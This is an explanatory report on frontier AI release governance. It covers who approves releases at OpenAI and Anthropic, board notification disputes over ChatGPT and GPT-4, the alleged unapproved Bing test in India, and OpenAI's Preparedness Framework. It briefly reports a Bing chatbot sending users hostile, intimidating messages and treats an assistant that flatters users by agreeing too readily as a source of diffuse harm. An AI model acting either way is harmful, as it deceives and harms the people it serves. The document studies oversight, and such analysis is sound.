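# Who decides to release a frontier AI model: when a team may decide and when a board must

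## Who can approve the release of an AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A company releases a model when it gives people outside the company access to the model or a changed version of it. Companies also call this external deployment. Someone must have the authority to approve a release before it happens.

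The authority to approve a model's release is a decision right, which means the recognised power to make a particular decision, as distinct from advising on it or hearing of it afterwards. This right could sit with the team that built the product, a committee of safety specialists, the chief executive or the board of directors. Outsiders often cannot tell who holds it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found no clear answer in the company's prospectus about who had the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. However, a prospectus deals mostly with shares and votes, and Anthropic sets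 out its approval rules in a separate safety policy.

### The chain of decisions

A company makes several decisions before it releases an AI model. It first decides to train the model, then chooses which tests to run and which results would count as a warning. Next, it decides whether its own staff and systems may use the model (internal deployment). Later decisions cover limited access for selected customers, general access, and the many updates made once the model is in use. A different person or body can be responsible for each decision.

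Anthropic delayed several stages of model development separately on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the company put off the early training of its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on future ones, and paused the general release of new advanced models. The release pause is less certain than the training delay, because the Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, mentions only the latter of the two.

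A developer can also widen access to a finished model in steps. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it had approved in advance, according to its *Changelog*. It opened its flagship GPT-6 Astra much faster. Business and Pro subscribers got the model a day after the first announcement, and cheaper Plus accounts got it a few hours later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* page. Developers can also attach conditions to a release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, because it judged that people could otherwise misuse Fable 5's skills in areas such as cybersecurity. Whoever approves a release therefore often has to decide who gets the model and with what protections, as well as whether to release it.

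Developers keep updating a model for as long as it is in use, and some changes reach the public by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally reduced it at a third. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the repair to 4 February, 25 days later. People cannot review a change they don't know about, which is one reason monitoring after release matters as much as approval before it.

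Earlier decisions also limit what the final one can achieve. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A board that considers only the release must rely on evidence that other people have already chosen. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by recommending that most of the risk work be done before the final training run begins, when there is no pressure from a launch date.

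### The possible deciders

Six bodies could hold the right to release, or some share of it. The table gives rough tendencies; a particular company may differ.

| Decider | What it typically knows | How fast it can act | What it stands to gain from a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The model's daily behaviour, users' complaints, recent fixes | Hours or days | A launch is the team's own success |
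| Safety committee (staff) | Test results and the weak points of the safeguards | Days or weeks | Less directly, though members work for the same company and may own its shares |
| Chief executive | The whole business, rivals' plans, a summary of the tests | Hours | Revenue, investors' confidence, a lead over rivals |
| Board committee | What staff present to it, plus its members' own expertise | Days or weeks | Depends on whether members own shares or also sit on the commercial board |
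| Full board | Strategy and finances; the tests at second hand | Usually weeks, faster in an emergency | The company's growth, for which shareholders hold it to account |
| Outside trust | Little about any single model | Months, since it acts mainly by choosing directors | Nothing financial, if its design works |

A staff committee advises executives, who can overrule it, whereas a board committee has authority over those executives. OpenAI has both. Anthropic's outside trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker, but it has no direct vote on a model's release.

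The chief executive's position is the hardest to judge. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", WPXI reports, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which creates a strong incentive to release. He still ordered the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it. One day's share price has many causes and does not prove that investors reward caution, but the rise makes it harder to assume that a chief executive under market pressure will always choose a faster release.

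Board members, too, can be influenced by the prospect of profit. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Notification, oversight and approval

Saying a board "has a role" in releases can mean three things. Suppose a company's new model is open only to fifty hospitals, and its chief executive wants to offer it to everyone from Monday.

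- *Notification*: the chief executive opens access on Monday and tells the board, perhaps on the same day. The board learns of the decision and has no part in it.
- *Oversight*: the board receives the plan and the test results, can ask questions, and can order a delay or close access again. If it does nothing, the model goes out.
- *Approval*: the model stays with the fifty hospitals until the board votes yes. If the board does nothing, nothing happens.

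If a board is too busy, divided or badly informed to act, the release goes ahead under oversight but is held up under approval. Oversight also depends on being able to reverse decisions, so intervening afterwards is worth very little when a release can't be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can prevent or limit them beforehand.

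### Why boards delegate most releases

The simplest reason to let teams approve some releases is that there are so many. OpenAI's changelog for developers has 35 entries for September and October 2026. Ten announce the release of a model, wider access to one, or a change in how one behaves. The rest concern features, prices and administration.

| Date (2026) | Release or change |
|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time |
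| 8 September | Two image models |
| 8 September | GPT-Rosalind, general availability for approved life-science researchers |
| 10 September | GPT-Live-1, a voice model, general availability |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 25 September | Repair of an image-handling fault in Sol and Luna |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 7 October | Update to the model behind the developers' "latest chat model" label |
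| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 30 October | GPT-6 Rosalind, for approved organisations |

That is one every six days. The count involves some judgement, since adding faster processing modes or new synthetic voices would raise it. The log also omits some changes inside the ChatGPT app. Even without counting updates, Anthropic's *Release notes* show model launches on 11 separate dates between 5 February and 7 October 2026, or one every three to four weeks.

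A board that met once a quarter might not have met at all during OpenAI's ten releases. A small board committee could meet every week and vote on each release, but its part-time members would have to give a fix for an image fault the same formal attention as a new flagship model. They would likely get into the habit of saying yes to releases.

Knowledge and speed are also reasons to let a team decide. The people who ran the tests understand them better than directors who read a summary, and some decisions cannot wait for a board meeting. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Requiring a board vote would only have left the faulty version in use for longer.

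This last case suggests separating the power to stop a release from the power to approve one, since a company can give the first to many people and the second to few. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer two models from other industries. In a rocket launch, a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. On the Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The drawback is that false alarms delay releases, and each delay matters to a company whose rivals are a few months behind.

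### Why some decisions stay at the top

The most obvious reason to have a board approve a release is conflict of interest, since the people who know most about a model often gain most from launching it. Campos and colleagues describe the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, with a specific duty to look further ahead. Without it, they argue, managers can chase short-term performance and ignore risks.

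The risk that a wrong release would do permanent damage is another reason for a board to decide. The time a board takes to read and argue matters little compared with that damage, and its review may be the last chance for anyone outside management to object.

The third consideration is accountability. A board can answer to shareholders, courts and the public in a way that a product team cannot, but when its members vote together, each can blame the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to be owned by a named individual, and they explicitly reject a committee as the owner. A release can have both a named owner and board accountability if an executive signs the proposal and the board also consents to it. If a board vote replaced the signature, no individual would be answerable for the release.

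Even a board with full power to approve a release depends on the information it receives. Campos and colleagues describe how each layer of management has reasons to report good results, so senior managers may hear only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk. The board is one layer above them and may hear even less. Other industries usually address this with an internal audit team that reports directly to a committee of the board, rather than to the managers whose work it checks.

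Delegating release decisions requires a stated rule for which ones need higher approval, because otherwise whoever labels a change "minor" has in effect approved it. Each level of approval to which decisions are assigned under the rule is called an escalation tier.

### Severity, spread, reversibility and diffuse harm

A natural basis for deciding who can approve a release is the harm it could do, judged by severity, spread and reversibility. Severity is how bad the harm is for the people or institutions affected, and spread is how many of them there are. Reversibility depends on whether the company can withdraw the release and whether anyone can repair the harm.

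Whether a company can withdraw a model depends heavily on how it released it. Anthropic records that it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. It could do this because it controlled access to the model. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for customers to run on their own infrastructure, and a company cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

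A model can cause severe harm without causing widespread harm. Suppose a model gives a small group the help it needs to build a weapon that kills thousands. The harm would be extreme, and it would be an identifiable event with a date and a list of victims. Withdrawing the model afterwards might stop the next group, but it would not reverse the deaths.

The second is a popular assistant that slightly worsens its users' judgement, perhaps by agreeing with them a little too readily. Suppose 400 million people use it and each makes one extra mistake a year that costs 25 dollars. The total is 10 billion dollars a year, though each user loses little. If a typical user has a thousand conversations a year, the fault causes a mistake in about one conversation in a thousand. This is diffuse harm, meaning many small or gradual effects across a large population, without a single identifiable event. The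 company could withdraw the model in an afternoon, but it may never discover the harm.

Existing methods of risk management suit the first model much better. Campos and colleagues ask each developer to state the most risk it will accept, ideally as probability multiplied by severity. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules similarly allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Both limits apply to distinct events, but the second model produces no such event, and multiplying probability by severity would help only if somebody already had a figure for the harm per user.

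A release that causes diffuse harm would probably not look important. Companies often adjust their assistants' manner. OpenAI made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational in January 2026, and in March it updated another model's tone and conversational flow, which it described as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks", the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nothing in OpenAI's notes on these changes suggests that either one hurt anyone, but changes of this sort could cause diffuse harm.

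If approval depended only on severity, the board would decide the weapon case and the product team would decide the assistant case. Using only spread would send the assistant case to the board, but also every routine change to any widely used product, so the board would again be voting every few days. Distinguishing the harmful update from the harmless ones requires an estimate of how much each user stands to lose, which the company may not have before release.

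## ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2022: what the board was and was not told

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which software developers could already use, so staff could reasonably see the launch as a new way to reach an existing product. The launch started what Fortune (2024) calls the generative AI frenzy, which shows that a change that looks minor beforehand can matter because of how many people take it up.

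### Who knew about ChatGPT

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and its job was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, then a director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). The Daily Journal reported that she repeated the claim in a video deposition played to jurors in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, report that Toner first saw ChatGPT in screenshots and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

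Toner's evidence is first-hand, she gave some of it under oath, and she should have received any notice sent to the board. However, she is only one witness, and she had fallen out badly with Altman. Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were also directors and presumably knew about the launch, so her complaint makes most sense as one about the directors who did not work at the company.

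OpenAI's public reply in 2024 did not address the claim. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale of why the earlier directors removed Altman in November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The review found that they did not base their decision on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That finding does not establish whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, pointed out that OpenAI had not released the report to the public or even to its employees, so outsiders could not check the finding.

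OpenAI did give Microsoft a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's public testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Standard. Microsoft had a practical need to know because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, hosted its technology and was building its models into Bing. But if the report is right, someone at OpenAI thought the launch was worth mentioning weeks ahead, which makes it harder to argue that the launch was too small to raise with the board.

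Toner's allegation concerns notification, the weakest of the three board roles. In her podcast account, she does not claim that a rule required Altman to tell the board, or that the directors would have stopped the launch. But directors cannot question or reverse a release they have not heard of, so a board that is not notified cannot exercise oversight either.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

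OpenAI and Microsoft had a formal joint committee for reviewing new models, the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government that October. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Bing. Microsoft said that the committee's processes dated from 2021 and that the committee had reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

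The dispute is about a test of Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald republished. He said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. He said the safety board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

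Microsoft was testing a chatbot on the public, and some of its replies were hostile. Digital Trends reported on a complaint, posted to Microsoft's support site on 23 November 2022, about rude replies from a chatbot called "Sidney". Fortune (2023) quotes an exchange with a user in India named Gupta, in which the chatbot wrote "You are alone and powerless" and said that reporting it would be futile. Neither account establishes which model produced the messages.

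Microsoft has given several accounts of what it was running:

- In February 2023 it said that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020, according to Semafor.
- In March 2023 it confirmed that the new Bing, by then open to people who had signed up for a preview, had used GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. This was the first release of GPT-4 that it acknowledged.
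- In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it set up the joint board's processes in 2021 and used them on GPT-4. Perhaps the committee existed before it took its later name or form.

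The evidence for the allegation was weak when Kokotajlo made it. He had no first-hand knowledge that approval was missing, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the claim rested on what some employees believed and that Microsoft denied it. The evidence became stronger in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that they found OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance, and Microsoft had first denied and later confirmed that the test involved GPT-4. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting, and Altman had not mentioned it.

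If Microsoft did confirm the use of GPT-4, its main defence from June 2024 no longer holds. The lack of approval is still an allegation, though fairly well supported. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, also reports that the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that the companies had bypassed the committee. This report adds little, given its source and that the longer account of her testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026) does not mention India.

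People outside both companies used the model in Microsoft's small test, apparently without knowing what it was, and some of them received hostile messages. Microsoft might also argue that a small test is not a release, but review would protect very few people if a company could avoid it by calling a launch a test.

### Three changes to GPT-4 and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that the same committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which was not yet public. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This allegation appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders' accounts.

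Toner's podcast interview is consistent with this story but doesn't confirm it. She said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, but she did not mention the three enhancements. She may also have been one of Hagey's sources, in which case the book and the interview are not independent evidence. Altman could have made an honest mistake, for instance if he thought that two pending approvals had gone through. Toner said that he could always offer an innocent explanation for any single case.

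A wrong report of approval, whatever its cause, does more damage than silence, because directors who might otherwise ask whether a review took place no longer have a reason to. The obvious remedy is for the committee to send its decisions directly to the directors.

Even a real approval is only as reliable as the testing behind it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an outside tester later described his time on the "red team", the group that looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before release. He recalled that only half of the roughly 30 participants were engaged and that most had little skill at writing prompts. This is one participant's impression of one part of the testing, but it suggests that directors needed to know how good a review was as well as whether it had happened.

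Musk's lawyers made a similar claim about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. They alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom the lawyers had hired as an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming the lawyers' facts, so his testimony is not evidence that the events happened. His principle is still useful here because, under it, skipping the review is a failure in itself.

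### How the launches got past review

A rule based on capability would probably have missed ChatGPT. The Deployment Safety Board's thresholds depended on what a model could do, and ChatGPT's model was closely related to one already on sale. The launch let anyone who could type a question use it, whereas people had previously needed some programming skill or a product that a developer had built.

OpenAI could not have known how many people would use ChatGPT, but it knew it was opening a free, general-purpose product to everyone. A company can therefore base a rule on who is allowed to use a release, which it knows on launch day, without forecasting how many people will use it.

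One can reasonably argue against making directors vote on every such launch, since most new products attract few users. Nobody in this dispute has shown that ChatGPT was unsafe to release in November 2022, so a vote might have delayed it for no benefit. But notifying the directors would have taken almost no effort, and it would have let them ask what OpenAI planned to do if the product became popular.

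If the allegations are true, the rule covered the launch in India and Microsoft ignored it. The rule required the committee's consent, but Microsoft could launch without anyone's help because it owned Bing and OpenAI had shared its new model with it. By the time the committee learned of the test from reports of Bing's behaviour, it could only order a halt, and by Kokotajlo's account it did not.

An approval right needs something to enforce it. OpenAI could have withheld the model until the committee recorded its approval, or the two companies could have agreed on a penalty for launching without it. Both options have drawbacks. Microsoft needed early access to build and test its product, and a partner that has invested billions of dollars will resist letting someone else control its access.

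The partnership also made it unclear who should act after someone broke the rule. OpenAI's directors could discipline Altman but not Microsoft's managers. They could have told Altman to raise the matter with Microsoft or to limit its access to later models, but only if they knew about the test.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Four directors, including Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour led to the decision, rather than any single act. The timing fits her account, since the board removed him almost a year after ChatGPT's launch. She said the decisive talks came in the autumn of 2023, when Sutskever raised serious concerns and two executives told directors they could not trust Altman.

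The events of 2022 mattered as examples of a wider problem, which was that the directors had stopped believing Altman, their main source of information about the company. In a deposition the same jury watched, McCauley described "real doubts" among the directors about whether to believe Altman, The Mendocino Voice reported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyers used such testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes, so jurors heard it as part of one side's case.

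These accounts can be reconciled with the WilmerHale review, because directors can lose confidence in what they hear about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. On that reading, both claims are correct: product safety was not the reason for the removal, as the review found, and Toner could not tell how well the safety processes worked, as she said.

The board had used its strongest power over a chief executive by firing Altman, but he returned within days. Taylor later said that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman to be reinstated and for the directors to resign. Toner attributes much of that support to fear of Altman, the money some staff stood to make from a coming share sale, and a belief that the company would otherwise collapse. McCauley resigned, and OpenAI appointed new board members.

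Dismissing Altman was also a poor remedy for the problems of 2022, which called for advance notice of a launch or a reliable record of what the safety committee had approved. Toner says the directors had been trying to set up better processes before they turned to removing him. In December 2023, OpenAI announced that a new safety advisory group would send its reports to management and the directors at the same time, so the board would no longer have to wait for the chief executive to pass them on (ETV Bharat).

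## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: advisers recommend, executives decide, a board committee oversees

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on when a model is safe enough to release. The *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the first version to 18 December 2023. That version created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a preparedness team, and it limited what OpenAI could release or keep developing at each level of risk. OpenAI (2025) says the team's job was to identify, forecast and measure dangerous abilities in new models.

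OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, published 15 April 2025) divides a release decision among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process.

### The harms and abilities that count

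Version 2 covers only severe harm. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has other safety measures for smaller harms.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new route with no ready precedent.

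| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
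| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it wrote version 2, so the default at that level is to halt further development, with no vote required, until it has.

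These rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) even if only staff use them, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, is one such change. The rules apply to a small update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A release whose risks an earlier safeguards review already addresses needs no new review, so version 2 of the framework in effect has a lower tier for repeat releases.

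The SAG has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This is one of the few decisions that version 2 gives to the advisers, and it matters because a model outside the framework skips all the later steps. But version 2 does not make any particular person responsible for bringing doubtful cases to the SAG, and a team that thinks its update is routine has no reason to ask. A change to a model's manner, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, may not make the model any better at biology or hacking.

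### From the first test to the launch

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might be able to help a novice make a known pathogen. Under version 2 of the framework, the model would go through seven steps.

1. *Automated tests.* Staff run tests whose warning levels they have set in advance. To imitate a determined attacker, they use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release.
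2. *Capabilities Report.* Staff compile the results, with anything that affects how to read them, and send them to the SAG.
3. *The SAG's finding.* The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, or a study in a biology laboratory. It weighs all the evidence and need not follow the test scores.
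4. *Safeguards Report.* If the model has crossed the threshold, staff set out each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well those safeguards work and how much risk is left. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious use, or limiting access to trusted laboratories.
5. *The SAG's recommendation.* The SAG can recommend release, ask for better evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.
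6. *Leadership's decision.* The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains.
7. *Oversight.* The SSC can review the decision and demand information about it.

OpenAI relies on automated tests in the first step because it now releases improved models so often. It treats the test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find ways to make the model do more.

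The fifth step depends heavily on judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but version 2 attaches no probability to that phrase. Two careful advisers could read the same report and disagree, and neither could prove the other had broken the rule, so it matters who settles the disagreement.

The SAG also considers the danger from other companies' models. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. This is a restrained form of the marginal risk argument, which holds that a release adds little danger because other models already pose it. A careless decision at another company could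 still lower the standard that OpenAI's approvers apply.

### If the chief executive rejects the advice

Appendix B of version 2 gives Leadership all the final decisions. Leadership can decide without the SAG, so the SAG cannot block a release by withholding its view. Leadership can also reject a recommendation and go ahead without first having to wait, face an appeal or explain itself to the directors.

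There would be some record of a rejection. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons, though it may redact them.

There is a good argument for letting one executive decide. Somebody has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of a release, and a named person is easier to hold to account than a committee. An advisory group with a veto could also stop a launch without having to answer for the consequences. But the SAG depends on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who often objected would have some reason to worry about reappointment,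 even if nobody threatened to drop them.

Under Appendix B, once Leadership has decided, the full board can reverse the decision or order a different course. The SSC gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from Leadership. On this text, the directors who follow safety most closely could not stop a launch themselves and would have to persuade their colleagues. The board oversees releases rather than approving them, because a release would go ahead if the directors did nothing.

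Version 2 also drops the 2023 promise that the SAG would report to the directors and management at the same time. The SAG's recommendations now go to Leadership, and the SSC can require information from Leadership. The directors may still hear from safety staff in practice, but under the written process they depend on the chief executive for information, as they did in 2022.

Leadership also decides whether to change the framework. The SAG reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, as it does for releases, and the same decision process follows. Executives can therefore change the thresholds that restrict their own launches, though the board can reverse their decision.

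### How the criteria leave out gradual harm

OpenAI tracks an ability under version 2 only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
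- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A biological weapon fits this list better than a popular assistant that slightly worsens its users' judgement, which doesn't meet the criteria. In the earlier example, 400 million users each lost 25 dollars a year, or 10 billion dollars in total. At that rate the loss would take 20 years to reach 200 billion dollars, about the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. Nobody has a test that would reveal the harm before release. It also builds up slowly, and OpenAI could stop it by withdrawing the model. If each user lost 750 dollars a year instead, the total would be 300 billion dollars and the harm would count as severe.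 It would still fail the requirements that it be measurable and that it be either immediate or beyond remedy.

A few slow harms could still meet the last criterion, because a harm can qualify by being irremediable. OpenAI describes AI self-improvement as "potentially irremediable", for instance, because a rapid acceleration in AI research could outpace the people overseeing it. An assistant that permanently weakened people's skills might also qualify. But OpenAI would need a way to measure that damage, and permanent effects take years to appear.

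The criteria sensibly limit which harms the SAG must consider, leaving it more time for pathogens and cyberattacks. But besides determining what staff test, they affect which harms reach the chief executive and the directors. A harm outside the tracked categories has no threshold and no Safeguards Report, so the framework has no step for referring it to them.

For example, the first version tracked persuasion as a risk, and version 2 removed it. OpenAI explained that the framework is for severe harms, as the company defines them, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these risks need solutions across society and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling where AI content comes from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures the company would rely on instead: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models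 should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

One can object that these measures govern how a model behaves and how people use it, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which the SAG must review a release. A model could be far more persuasive than its predecessor and pass through all seven steps without anyone writing a report on its persuasiveness. It is also odd to treat the harm as too small or too slow. Version 2 counts a risk as new if AI lets people do something familiar at a new scale or cost, and cheap, personal persuasion of millions of people seems at least a possible example.

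OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control of a model. It has a table of risk tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

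That argument is reasonable for influence operations, because testing a model in isolation cannot show who will use it to run a thousand false accounts, and the accounts leave evidence once they are running. The argument is less convincing for slow effects on ordinary users, which break no rule and give an investigator nothing obvious to find. Monitoring also comes too late to inform the decision to release.

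The 2026 policy sets a much lower threshold for severe harm: more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage. But the losses must arise "from a single incident". The 10-billion-dollar assistant would cause ten times that damage without any single incident reaching the threshold.

### What the board gained after 2023

The directors' powers over a release changed three times in less than two years.

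| Date | Who holds the power | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The board | Reverse management's decisions |
| September 2024 | The SSC, along with the full board | Delay a launch until OpenAI addresses safety concerns |
| April 2025 | The board, with the SSC reviewing | Reverse a decision or order a different course |
| October 2025 | The SSC, as a committee of the non-profit | Require safeguards, up to halting a release |

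The change of September 2024 followed a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. It would also receive reports on monitoring after launch and meet regularly with safety staff. The committee had already reviewed the tests of o1, which OpenAI released that month. The update's phrase "along with the full board" left it unclear whether the SSC could delay a launch alone.

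In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. California and Delaware could have objected to the restructuring, and their attorneys general negotiated conditions. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general described these conditions as concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized".

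Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, count 20 concessions. Several affect releases directly:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only its mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC belongs to the non-profit and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
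- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the non-profit's board and may observe the company's board meetings.
- The company must supply the staff and resources that the non-profit reasonably needs.

The right of approval would be a major change if it means that OpenAI cannot release a model until the SSC approves it, because the power to halt a release is only oversight. OpenAI has not published the contract or, as Not For Private Gain points out, explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the SSC must approve every major model, only some, or none unless it chooses to step in.

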